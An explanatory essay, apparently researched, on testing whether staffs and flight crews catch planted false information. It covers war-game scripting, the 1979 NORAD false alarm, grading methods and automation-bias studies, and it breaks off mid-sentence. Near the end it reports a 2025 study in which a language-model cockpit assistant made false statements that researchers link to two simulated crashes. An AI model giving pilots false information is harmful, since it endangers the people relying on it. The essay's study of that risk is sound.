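The argument over script and free play became public after Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise that US Joint Forces Command ran in July and August of that year. It involved about 13,500 people and combined live troops with computer simulation. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing force.

Van Riper expected the American side to strike first, so he attacked before it could. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic eavesdropping, then hit the approaching fleet with missiles and small boats. The simulation counted 16 American ships as sunk. The controllers restored the ships and continued the exercise. Van Riper complained that they then restricted how his forces could fight, and he gave up command partway through. In his view, the organisers had scripted the exercise so that the American side had to win,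 despite promising free play.

Senior officers defended the reset. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that there was no point in killing a force on the first day and leaving it idle for the rest of the exercise. Joint Forces Command had live troops for a limited period and wanted to try a list of new methods with them. It denied rigging the result, but later conceded in its final report that controllers had eventually constrained the opposing force so much that the outcome was scripted, ensuring an American operational victory.

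Pace was right that the exercise had to go on, since thousands of people had other things to practise. But Van Riper's complaint is more serious, because beating an opponent who isn't allowed to fight freely can't show that the new methods work.

By the time the controllers restored the fleet, the exercise had already shown that it was vulnerable to that attack, so the reset did not have to destroy any evidence. The controllers of the bridge inject could similarly record at 09:50 that the staff had missed the error, then move the column to the far bank and continue the exercise. The brigade's final report would be misleading, though, if it mentioned the successful crossing but left out that the controllers had moved the tanks.

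### Why controllers limit false information

There seems to be no public count of how often exercise organisers give staffs false reports. Organisers have reason to limit them, because exercises are expensive and each section of the headquarters has its own objectives. In the bridge example, the organisers might have scheduled an enemy counterattack on the far bank for 12:30, to exercise the artillery and medical planners. If the tanks don't arrive until 14:10 because an intelligence officer didn't open an image, those planners have nothing to do for most of the afternoon.

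Controllers can delay the counterattack or move the column by decree, but the easiest solution is to give the staff a hint. At 08:00 the response cell pretends to notice the missing span and sends a correction. The operations section then changes the route and the exercise stays on schedule, but only because a second message told the staff the answer. Unless the log records the hint, people who read it later won't be able to tell that the staff didn't catch the error themselves.

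The best official evidence of this pressure comes from cyber attacks in US exercises. The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), sponsors "red teams", which imitate enemy hackers by attacking the networks a command uses in an exercise. In its tests and assessments for fiscal year 2015, DOT&E found that the teams were often in a position to degrade the command's mission, but exercise authorities seldom let them attack as fully as an advanced enemy would.

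The authorities also often refused to let the opposing force use stolen data for physical attacks. If a red team stole a file showing a fuel depot's location, for instance, the opposing force might not be allowed to bomb the depot. The staff would then suffer no consequences from the theft and might never find out about it.

DOT&E attributed the reluctance to the many other training objectives in the same exercises. Reporting on 2017, DOT&E found that the major commands still usually trained in a "relatively benign cyber environment". In another assessment, DOT&E warned that the restrictions gave troops and leaders a false sense of confidence.

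These findings cover cyber attacks of all kinds. They don't show how often the authorities allowed open failures, such as a network shutdown, or false information, such as a changed grid reference in a database. Altered data should worry a controller at least as much as a shutdown. When a network fails, the staff knows about it and the controllers can restore it after an hour. A false grid reference may get into orders, maps and fire plans before anyone notices, and the controllers then have to trace every copy.

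To protect this kind of training, DOT&E recommends that every major exercise include a cyber "fight-through objective", which requires the staff to carry on its mission under attack. This changes the controllers' incentives, because disruption becomes one of the exercise's intended results. The same approach would work for false reports. If "the staff checks route reports" is a formal objective, a late column counts as a result of the exercise and not just a disruption to it.

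The alternative is to hold a separate event. Exercises remain the main setting for DOT&E's cyber assessments, but its campaigns also include events outside exercises that examine particular parts of a mission and its defences. A headquarters could do the same with false reports and have no counterattack to protect. But officers who attend a half-day event about information quality will be looking for bad information, and they won't have forty other messages to deal with. Placing the false report near the end of a full exercise avoids both problems and puts few later objectives at risk, although by then the staff may be unusually tired or have learned how the controllers work.

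### The NORAD false alarm of November 1979

Realistic false data is also dangerous if it gets out of the rehearsal. On 9 November 1979, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attack, received false indications of a mass Soviet attack. Hart and Goldwater (1980) told the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that simulated data had accidentally entered NORAD's computer system.

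Accounts differ about how the data got there. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the popular version, in which a technician mistakenly loaded a training tape into a NORAD computer. The U.S. Space Force describes a planned test of new warning software, with a simulated third world war on an off-line backup system and hundreds of artificial launch messages. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, also refers to test data, not a training tape, in its 1981 review of the failures, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*.

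NORAD's own investigators never determined the cause. After four months of tests, Hartinger (1980), the general who commanded NORAD, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that they could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. It is therefore safer to say that a simulated attack reached live warning displays than to blame a technician's carelessness with a tape.

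The November alarm reached the second of three steps in NORAD's procedure. The first step was a conference of duty officers. The second, a threat assessment conference, brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third was a conference that would have included the president, and as of October 1980 nobody had ever called one. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the alarm woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who was about to telephone President Carter when he learned that it was false. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, later wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", according to the Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

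People caught the error by checking a separate source. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that NORAD contacted its radar sites, which detected no missiles, and that some officers had been sceptical from the start because tension between the two countries was low. The warning system was designed to allow this kind of check. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine and ground radars tracked the missile itself, so staff could compare data from one with data from the other.

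A second false alarm, on 3 June 1980, was easier to recognise. A faulty chip was randomly replacing zeros with twos in the messages that NORAD sent to other command posts. Hart and Goldwater report that the duty officers dismissed the data within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Looking for a logical pattern would probably have helped much less in November, because designers write a simulated attack to look like a real one.

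NORAD and the Air Force changed their equipment and procedures after the two alarms. Hartinger described plans for a test facility away from NORAD's headquarters, so that technicians would not have to test software on the live system. NORAD also changed the message it used to check its lines. The old message had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, so a single wrong digit could turn a line check into an alarm. At Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, the duty officer had been under orders to alert the bomber and tanker force at any indication of attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's data with what the sensors sent him directly. GAO told Congress in 1985 that the repairs for both alarms, including the test facility, had cost more than $16 million.

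The bridge inject could cause a smaller accident of the same kind. If the staff uses its operational computers for the exercise, the false message may still be in the reporting database when the brigade deploys to a real river. Exercise staffs normally mark their messages as exercise traffic, which doesn't give the test away because true and false reports carry the same mark. But an officer who copies the bridge's status onto a map may not copy the mark. The controllers therefore need a list of every false item they released, and someone has to delete each one after the exercise.

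## How graders decide whether bad information was caught

After a rehearsal, graders have to decide whether the crew or staff caught the planted error. The evidence may be a single remark in a cockpit or two entries in a busy headquarters log. Graders can disagree about what they saw, and a crew can avoid the consequences of an error without noticing it.

### From a vague quality to a yes or no

Graders differ on what "good communication" means. To address this, the FAA recommends choosing one act that the scenario should prompt, such as the first officer's report of the passenger count, and grading only whether he did it at the right time and in the right way. The FAA says this technique lets airlines train evaluators to grade crew resource management (CRM) as consistently as they grade technical skills.

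For the false load sheet, which lists 128 passengers when 148 are on board, the item might read, "Before take-off, either pilot points out that the cabin count differs from the load sheet." The grader answers yes or no and writes down the time. The time matters because a crew that speaks up at the gate can get a new sheet in a few minutes, but by the runway it has already used the wrong weight to calculate its speeds.

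A grade sheet collects such items for one event set. *A Framework for Understanding Crew Performance Assessment Issues* (Baker and Dismukes, 2002) includes a sample sheet for an event set that begins with an oil filter warning. The sheet lists four CRM behaviours, such as gathering information to analyse the situation, and the grader marks each as performed, partially performed or not performed. The grader rates three technical items on a scale from "repeat", meaning the crew must do the event set again after more training, to "excellent", and then grades the crew and each pilot overall.

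The sample also has a "missed" box, for a grader who was too busy running the simulator or playing the controller to see whether the crew did something. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *GM2 ORO.FC.231(d)(1) Evidence-based training* lets instructors enter "not observed" in exceptional cases when they could not assess a competency. But on a grade sheet that Delta Air Lines tried, "not observed" meant that the crew had failed to do something. Anyone who pools the two kinds of record will count as misses some catches that nobody saw.

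Even with good items on the grading sheet, the official grade may not depend on them. The ATA working group wanted evaluators to grade the outcome of each event set rather than rate individual skills. The FAA still bases the line operational evaluation (LOE) on outcomes, although airlines now grade each phase of flight. The FAA also lets airlines omit a pass-or-fail CRM grade because it assumes that poor CRM will almost always cause a technical failure the evaluator can record. That assumption fails if the designers plant a false load sheet but choose a runway long enough for a safe take-off at the true weight. A crew that misses the error takes off without trouble and may get a normal grade.

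Baker and Dismukes add that research had raised doubts about whether instructors base their overall grades on the behaviours they tick. An airline that wants to know how many crews caught the error should therefore count the answers to that one item and ignore the overall grades.

### How well graders agree

Goldsmith, Johnson and colleagues, in *As Assessment of Instructor/Evaluator's Inter-rater Reliability*, showed 28 Delta instructors the same 25-minute video of a crew flying a line operational evaluation (LOE). The grade sheet had 29 items, of which the crew performed 23 and omitted six. The instructors matched the answer key on an average of 79.6 percent of the items, with individual scores ranging from 52 to 97 percent. The average correlation between two instructors' marks was only .38, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, though the researchers warn that correlation is a poor measure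 for yes-or-no marks.

The instructors erred more often in the crew's favour. They marked 17 percent of the performed actions as not done and 32 percent of the omitted actions as done. For example, the crew did not anticipate that it might run low on fuel, but more than a third of the instructors credited it with doing so.

Mistakes of this kind would hide missed errors. If 25 of 100 crews catch the false load sheet and graders err at the same rates as the Delta instructors, the graders will record about 21 of the 25 catches, but they will also credit about 24 of the 75 crews that missed the error. The airline will then count 45 catches. If a stronger group has 90 crews that catch the error, the airline will count only 78, so a difference of 65 crews between the two groups will appear in the records as a difference of 33.

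Other graders might do better, because the Delta instructors were using the sheet for the first time and misread some of its items. They were also used to writing on a grade sheet only when a pilot fell below standard, which might explain why they gave credit so freely. But they only had to watch a video, while an evaluator in a simulator also has to run the flight.

George Mason University's *Scientific Evaluation of Aircrew Performance* reports better agreement from rater training at a regional airline. Over five event sets, the agreement index was .86 for CRM and .85 for technical performance, out of a maximum of 1. The index compares the spread of the graders' marks with the spread that random marking would produce, so these figures can't be compared directly with Delta's 79.6 percent. They suggest that graders can agree as closely about CRM as about technical performance.

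Graders can also agree and all be wrong. The CAA warns in *GM2 ORO.FC.231(d)(2) Evidence-based training* that a whole community of instructors may grade too high or too low. If a first officer reads "128" aloud from the false sheet and every evaluator accepts that as a check of the passenger count, the results will be useless even though the evaluators agree perfectly.

Baker and Dismukes therefore recommend training graders against "gold standards". To set the standard, expert instructors grade a video independently and then settle their differences. Trainees grade the same video and compare their marks with the experts' marks and reasons, as well as with one another's. Research on supervisors who rate employees supports this kind of training, but no airline had yet applied it when Baker and Dismukes wrote. For planted errors, the videos should include a crew that confidently reads out the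 wrong number and another that checks the number but says little.

Whether a crew noticed a wrong figure may remain hard to grade even after such training. Gontar and Hoermann (2015), in *Reliability of Instructor Pilots' Non-Technical Skills Ratings*, found that instructors rated social skills more reliably than cognitive ones, and that their ratings were more reliable when workload was high. Noticing a wrong figure is a cognitive task, and crews often have to do it when workload is low, while reading their paperwork.

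### Event-based measurement of military staffs

In a headquarters, many people act at once and no single observer can follow them all. A method called TARGETs (targeted acceptable responses to generated events or tasks), which Jennifer Fowlkes and colleagues published in 1994 for training aircrews, leaves the observer less to judge on the spot. The designers plan an event and list the acceptable responses in advance, using written procedures and expert advice. During the exercise, the observer marks each response as present or absent.

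*Measurement of Command/Control Staff Performance in Tactical Training Environments* describes how McCluskey, Fowlkes and colleagues adapted the method for the artillery staffs of two US Army divisions in 1997 and 1998. They linked nine checklists to items on the exercise's events list, and used another six for activities whose timing depended on the staff, such as update briefings. In the second exercise, observers carried handheld computers that opened the right checklist at the scheduled time.

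One checklist applied when a message reported contact with the leading enemy units. The observer recorded whether the operations section:

- coordinated the intelligence within the operations centre;
- plotted it and brought it to the attention of the officer in charge;
- made sure that others received it;
- compared it with the decision support template, which links expected events to the commander's decisions;
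- discussed its implications with the targeting section.

The possible marks were yes, no, not applicable and no opportunity.

This list is sensible for a true report, but a staff could also score five out of five by promptly plotting a false one and spreading it through the headquarters. For the false message about the northern bridge, the checklist would need an item such as "compares the message with the drone image before telling operations that the bridge is intact".

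The first staff's score rose from about 35 percent of items on day one to about 75 percent on day three, while the second staff's stayed near 65 percent. About 31 percent of all marks were "not applicable" or missing, mostly because of confusion over unit movements that the exercises never played out. Each staff section had only one observer, so the results can't show whether a second observer would have agreed. However, *Development of a Methodology for Assessing Military Team Processes* reports that people without subject expertise could rate teams accurately and reliably by watching them in a command-and-control exercise.

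After an exercise, military units usually hold an after-action review. The participants and observers compare what the unit meant to do with what happened, discuss why the two differed and decide what to change. The review can fill gaps in the log, such as whether the duty officer misread the drone image or never opened it.

But the person leading the review has to ask about the bridge before revealing that it was down. Once officers know the truth, some will sincerely remember doubts they didn't have. It would be better to have everyone first write down what they believed about the bridge at 08:30, when the order to move was due, and which sources they had looked at.

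### The four steps of a catch

The graders' task becomes clearer if they divide a catch into four steps: noticing, checking, concluding and acting.

| Step | The false load sheet | What the grader can record |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The first officer hears "148" and sees "128" on the sheet | A remark or question, or the pilot's account in the debriefing |
| Checking | He asks the dispatcher which figure is current | The call and its time |
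| Concluding | The pilots decide that the sheet predates the late passengers | What they tell each other |
| Acting | They get a new sheet and recalculate speeds and trim | The new figures in the computer before take-off |

Noticing is the hardest step to observe because it happens in somebody's head. Checking usually leaves better evidence, such as a phone call or an opened file.

An outcome grade can confuse luck with scrutiny. Suppose that four crews receive the false sheet:

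- The first completes all four steps.
- The second notices nothing, but another passenger arrives late, the dispatcher sends a new sheet as a matter of routine, and the crew takes off with the right weight.
- The third sees that the flight plan and the load sheet disagree about the fuel, looks into it, and wrongly concludes that the flight plan is out of date.
- In the fourth, the first officer works out that the sheet is wrong but gives up when the captain brushes him off.

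A grader who looks only at the take-off weight will pass the first two crews and fail the others, even though the second crew scrutinised nothing and the third and fourth scrutinised a good deal. The third and fourth crews also need different training, the third in weighing evidence and the fourth in speaking up and listening.

Under the UK CAA's *AMC4 ORO.FC.231(d)(1) Evidence-based training*, instructors should consider the outcome together with how many of the expected behaviours a pilot showed when the situation required them, and how often. A similar approach would work for planted errors, provided the grader records each step separately before giving an overall grade.

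The steps also help with borderline cases. If the duty officer logs the conflict between the bridge message and the image but nobody tells operations, the officer gets credit for noticing, but the headquarters hasn't caught the error because it still sent its tanks to the broken bridge. A crew that corrects the fuel on the load sheet but not the number of passengers has caught one of two errors, and the grader should record each separately.

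Small losses at each step add up. If 90 percent of the crews that reach each of the four steps complete it, about 66 percent of all crews (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) catch the error.

### Why graders must include correct advice

A catch rate alone can't separate scrutiny from blanket distrust, so graders also need to measure how often people reject correct advice.

Suppose that planning software gives each of two staffs 20 route recommendations, ten wrong and ten sound. Both staffs reject nine of the wrong ones, but staff A rejects three of the sound ones and staff B rejects nine. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a staff rejects, which is 0.9 for both. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound recommendations that it rejects, which is 0.3 for staff A and 0.9 for staff B.

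Psychologists combine the two rates in a sensitivity index called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes about 1.28, and 0.3 becomes about −0.52. Staff A's d′ is therefore 1.28 − (−0.52), or about 1.8. Staff B's is 1.28 − 1.28, or 0, which means staff B cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones, even though it "caught" as many errors as staff A.

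The formula assumes that every recommendation seems wrong to the staff to some degree, and that the wrong ones seem more so on average. The staff rejects a recommendation when this impression passes a threshold. d′ is the distance between the average impressions for right and wrong recommendations, and it doesn't depend on the threshold. A more trusting staff with a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 also has a d′ of about 1.8.

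The better threshold depends on the consequences of a mistake. A crew that wrongly rejects a load sheet loses a few minutes, so it can reasonably be suspicious, but a headquarters that wrongly rejects a warning of an attack may lose soldiers.

Graders should not count a query as a rejection. A crew that calls the dispatcher about a correct load sheet and then uses it has checked the sheet and accepted it. If graders called this a false alarm, they would penalise the habit of checking, which they want to encourage.

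Some of the sound advice should also look surprising. If every sound route is obvious and every wrong route is odd, a staff can get a high d′ by rejecting whatever looks odd. For example, the organisers might include a long detour that is correct because a bridge on the short route is down.

The index also needs an adjustment when the numbers are small. A staff that rejects all 10 wrong recommendations has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. Analysts commonly add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of recommendations, which turns 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11, or about 0.95.

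### How many catches are enough

Suppose 20 crews fly the load sheet scenario and all catch the error. If the true miss rate were 14 percent, the chance of this result would still be about 5 percent (0.86²⁰). The airline can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that its true miss rate is below about 14 percent. If one crew misses the error, that limit rises to about 22 percent.

To show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 percent, the airline needs 299 catches in a row, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. If one crew misses, the airline needs to test more than 299 crews.

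These limits assume that the crews are representative and haven't warned one another, and that the graders make no mistakes. If graders recorded 32 percent of misses as catches, as the Delta instructors did with omitted actions, and never recorded a catch as a miss, 20 perfect grade sheets would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 20 percent.

A large airline could put 299 crews through the same event set, though keeping it secret for that long would be difficult. An army can't run 299 brigade exercises to test one false report, and each exercise provides close to one observation for estimating how often staffs catch an error. Forty officers in one headquarters don't count as 40 observations because they share a log, a map and a commander. When one officer announces that the bridge is down, the other 39 know it too.

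Planting ten false reports in one exercise provides less evidence than running ten separate exercises with different staffs, because the same people handle all ten reports with the same habits, and they will probably look harder for the rest once they have caught the first. McCluskey and colleagues collected 4,676 marks in their two exercises, which is plenty for describing how those two staffs worked, but the sample is still only two staffs.

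### Training and testing

An airline that wants to know how its crews normally behave has to decide whether to attach consequences to the result. A pilot's qualification may depend on an LOE, so pilots have a strong reason to check the paperwork more carefully than usual. The LOE then measures how well they check a load sheet when their jobs depend on it, and they may do this much better than they would at the end of a long day.

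Baker and Dismukes looked informally at several airlines' grade sheets and found that very high and very low grades often required a written justification, while middle grades did not. They suspect that the extra work biases instructors towards middle grades, although they don't think an instructor would knowingly pass an unsafe pilot.

Line-oriented flight training (LOFT) is ungraded, so pilots have less reason to act for the observer's benefit. It is also safer for them to admit in the debriefing that they saw the wrong number and did nothing about it. That admission may be the only evidence that they noticed it. But LOFT leaves few records that an airline could analyse later.

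One compromise would be to use LOFT and have the facilitator fill in a short form on the four steps. The airline could store the forms without names, separately from the pilots' training records. Pilots would still face some consequences, since a poor performance in LOFT leads to extra training, and the airline couldn't track individual pilots from year to year. But it would have a usable count of how many crews took off with the false weight and the step at which each went wrong. An army could do the same by sending the forms from an exercise to a research team instead of the brigade commander's superior, who decides on the commander's next promotion.

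## What pilots do when a cockpit aid is wrong

In 1998 Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and two colleagues published an experiment in which a cockpit computer falsely reported an engine fire. Twenty-five airline pilots each flew a simulator alone. They normally flew aircraft with "glass cockpits", where computer screens replace most of the dials.

### The false engine fire

In an experiment described in Aviation Today, pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The screen that lists faults showed an engine fire message, while the other engine indications stayed normal. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire that they could check. Almost all the pilots still shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose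 a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Pilots train to act quickly on a fire warning, so some of them may have shut down the engine as a drill, without judging whether the warning was right. That would still be a concern, because following the drill on a false message means shutting down a healthy engine.

When the pilots described how they had decided, they were also likely to remember signs that confirmed a fire but that the simulator had never shown. The researchers called this "phantom memory".

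Phantom memory makes it hard to grade a rehearsal from what pilots say afterward. A pilot may sincerely but wrongly say in the debriefing that he checked the engine temperature, even if the facilitator asks him before revealing that the fire was false. The grader needs evidence from the flight itself, which in a research simulator can include a record of where the pilot looked.

The researchers also tried to make some pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt responsible for how they used the automation did check more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this only when they went back over the data, and pilots who check a lot may be more inclined to call themselves responsible. By contrast, in an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000, students held accountable for their accuracy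 made fewer errors. A graded check may therefore increase a professional's scrutiny less than one would expect.

In an earlier simulation, by Mosier, Palmer and Degani in 1992, crews had to decide which of two engines was more badly damaged. Some crews had a paper checklist, and others had an electronic one that sensed the aircraft's condition and recommended an action. According to Aviation Today, 75 percent of the crews with the electronic checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of those with the paper one.

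### Students with and without a monitoring aid

Every pilot in the 1998 experiment had the computer, so the results could not show whether they would have watched the engine more closely without one. Skitka's console experiment, published in a journal in November 1999, compared students who had a computer aid with students who did not.

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They watched gauges, used a joystick to follow a moving circle, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced both gauge and map events. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, gave a wrong directive on another six, and was right on the remaining 88.

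| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missed, of the six events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Both groups faced the same six unannounced events. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of them, and students without it missed 3 percent, so people who had an aid really did watch less carefully. (At one point the final report gives the aided students 65 percent accuracy on these events, but 2.44 misses out of six leave only 59 percent. The 65 percent matches the share of wrong directives they followed.)

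Only one student resisted all six wrong directives, and 23 percent of the aided group followed every one, despite the warning that the aid could be wrong. On average, the aided students guessed it was right about 82 percent of the time, well below the true figure. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

Overall, the aided students still gave about five more correct responses than the unaided students, because the aid helped so much on the 88 ordinary events. An experimenter who counted only the planted errors would have concluded that the aid made performance much worse.

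These participants were students with ten minutes' practice and only course credit at stake, so the exact rates are weak evidence about airline pilots. The difference between the groups is more useful, and it is in the same direction as in the pilots' results.

### Failing to look and failing to believe

A student who follows a wrong directive may never have looked at the gauges, or may have read them and believed the computer instead. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with a written problem. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the problem. The versions varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the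 nearest airport.

On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01. Students generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. Distance to the airport made no difference. Skitka concludes that people at the console made commission errors because they did not look at the gauges, rather than because they looked and trusted the computer more.

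The written problem can't prove this, because it presented the information to the students and gave them time to think. In later laboratory work by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues, some participants followed a wrong diagnosis even after opening all the data that contradicted it. Probably some people don't look at the contradicting data and others look without taking it in, and both failures matter for grading. If the duty officer in the bridge example opens the drone image, he has done more than most of these students did, but he may still not realise that the centre span is missing.

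Checking can also go wrong after someone has noticed a problem. Inside Science reports an experiment, published in 2014 by NASA psychologist Stephen Casner, in which 16 pilots faced simple failures of the airspeed indicator, altimeter and heading indicator. The pilots were good at noticing that something was wrong but weaker at working out what it was. Casner said that pilots don't really learn how to plan an investigation.

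### A second person, a prompt and training

An airliner has two pilots, and a second person ought to double the chances of catching an error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Automation bias and errors* (2000) with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped watch the display. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

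The pairs did no better than the students working alone. On average, the participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31 percent) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. If two people watched independently and each missed 31 percent of the events, both would miss only about 10 percent, far fewer than the pairs missed. The second student also had 75 multiplication problems to do, as a stand-in for a co-pilot's other work, and may have watched the display very little. Real co-pilots are busy too, but they have been trained to cross-check.

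Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every directive, and it had no effect. The experimenters also varied the instructions:

- Students who heard that they could verify the directives followed 3.84 of the six wrong ones.
- Students who heard that they must verify them followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement.
- Students who also learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error followed 2.59.

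Students who learned about the bias did better, but they still obeyed more than two wrong directives out of six. None of the instructions reduced omission errors. This makes sense, because a directive gives students something to check, but when the aid is silent they have to keep watching the gauges without a prompt.

The evidence for pilots is thinner. In a companion study published in 2001, Mosier and colleagues tested professional two-person crews at NASA's Ames Research Center. The crews still made automation errors despite improved displays and instructions to verify, and some again remembered signs of fire that had not been there. But as Skitka points out, the study had no comparable group of pilots flying alone. It therefore can't show whether a second pilot reduces the problem, only that having one does not eliminate it.

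Practice with failures may work better than warnings. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey asked 24 participants to manage a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Everyone knew that the aid could be wrong, but only half saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. That half later checked more of the relevant data before accepting a diagnosis. But the training did not fully prevent participants from following the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis in the main session.

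Their training covered only confident wrong diagnoses, and operators improved at checking diagnoses. It would not teach an operator to notice a fault that the aid never mentioned. An airline that wants its crews to catch both kinds of failure should probably train them with some false messages and some missing ones.

A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in novices and experts and in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. This supports the main findings of the 1990s. Two of the training experiments did reduce the problem, so the review's conclusion is consistent with them only if "prevent" means "eliminate".

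### When the aid recommends a plan

A fire message is either true or false, and a pilot can check it against a few indicators. A recommended route is harder to judge, because it depends on many considerations and may be worse than another route without being false. Modern AI advice is usually more like the recommended route.

Layton, Smith and McCoy studied such advice in 1994 with thirty airline pilots, who had to reroute in flight because of bad weather. One version of the planning tool let a pilot sketch routes on a map and see the consequences. Another also searched for a route within limits the pilot set, such as maximum turbulence. The most automated version proposed a route before the pilot asked for one.

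In one problem, the computer's route was poor because its model did not account for uncertainty in the forecast. Pilots who received that route automatically were more likely to accept it and explored fewer alternatives. The same researchers found similar effects in a later study, published in 1997, that included airline dispatchers.

The wording of an aid's advice can also matter. In 2001 Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder published an experiment on in-flight icing in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Ice on the wing and ice on the tailplane can both make an aircraft stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite, so using the wrong one makes things worse. Nine pilots had a display showing where the ice was, nine had one showing what to do, and nine had no aid.

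Accurate information helped, whether the aid reported the problem or told the pilot what to do. When the information was wrong, pilots with an aid did worse than pilots without one, especially if the aid gave commands. A pilot can follow a command without working out the recovery himself. If he reads "ice on tailplane" instead, he still has to work it out, and while doing so he may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as it should.

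*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest modern equivalent. The researchers gave 32 professional pilots a tablet that helped them choose another airport when they could not reach their destination. Each pilot flew alone in a desktop simulator, with eight pilots using each of four versions of the system.

In the most revealing scenario, a power cut closes Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The tablet's top recommendation is Hanover, which is nearby, has good weather and is the usual alternative. But the system ignores traffic, and Hanover is filling up because every other aircraft bound for Hamburg also needs somewhere to land. The researchers had told the pilots that the system considered only what appeared in its table, so the pilots had enough information to find the flaw.

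Six of the eight pilots who received recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic. Only one of the eight who saw the same table without recommendations or coloured warnings did so. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2 percent of the time, according to the researchers' one-sided test. With eight pilots in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The estimated sixfold increase in risk has a 95 percent interval from 0.92 to 39, which includes no increase. No later experiment seems to have repeated this comparison.

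In the recommendation group, the two pilots who thought of the traffic had both ignored the recommendations and come up with their own options. This is weak evidence that thinking independently helped them, because there were only two such pilots and careful pilots may be more likely both to ignore a recommendation and to think of traffic.

The other two versions gave intermediate results. One continuously highlighted possible problems at nearby airports but recommended nothing, and four of its eight users chose Hanover without considering traffic. It marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's. Several pilots judged the wet runways harmless but found the red hard to ignore, so a system can push people towards a bad choice without recommending it. The last version combined the highlights with recommendations, and three of its eight users made the same error.

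Another scenario shows how hard it is to write bad advice. A passenger has a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the system recommends Casablanca. Zhang and colleagues expected pilots to resist this recommendation, because four other pilots had told them they would go to Faro in Portugal or return to Tenerife. But 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who saw no advice, because it was about ten minutes closer. Without the group that saw no advice, the researchers could have scored Casablanca as the wrong answer and mistaken good judgement for automation bias.

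The system in this study ranked airports with a formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, so it was not really AI in the current sense. The difference may not matter much to a pilot, since the formula used so many criteria that nobody could easily tell why one airport ranked above another. But unlike a language model, the system could not hold a conversation or invent a fact.

### Assistants built on language models

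In *A Pilot Study*, presented in March 2025, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues tested two cockpit aids with twenty-three volunteers, many of them private pilots. The volunteers flew a small propeller aircraft out of the mountain airport at Telluride, Colorado, in scenarios based on fatal accidents. One group could question Claude 3 Opus, a general-purpose language model from early 2024 that could also search aircraft manuals and other aviation material. The other group had LISA, a purpose-built system that compared the state of the aircraft with past accidents and issued short alerts without being asked.

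In one scenario the engine was not producing full power, and the only safe choice was to abandon the take-off. The engine speed read 2,500 revolutions per minute, when a healthy engine would show at least 2,650. Every pilot with the language model took off and crashed, while 80 percent of those with LISA avoided the accident. In the other scenario the engine worked, but the heat, the terrain and a tempting wind made the obvious runway dangerous. Thirty-six percent of the pilots with the language model climbed to safety, compared with all of those with LISA. Arnold and colleagues attribute two of the crashes directly to false statements by the language model.

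Those two crashes are a warning, but the experiment can't show how often pilots accept false statements from such a model. The model's errors weren't scripted, so different pilots faced different ones and some may have faced none. No pilots flew unaided, so nobody can tell whether the language model made pilots worse or just failed to help them. Claude 3 Opus is several generations old, and newer models may make fewer or different errors.

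LISA's success doesn't show that pilots examined its advice either, because a pilot who obeyed every alert without thinking would have done very well. To find out whether pilots examine the advice, the researchers would have to make some of it wrong.

Other recent trials have studied different questions:

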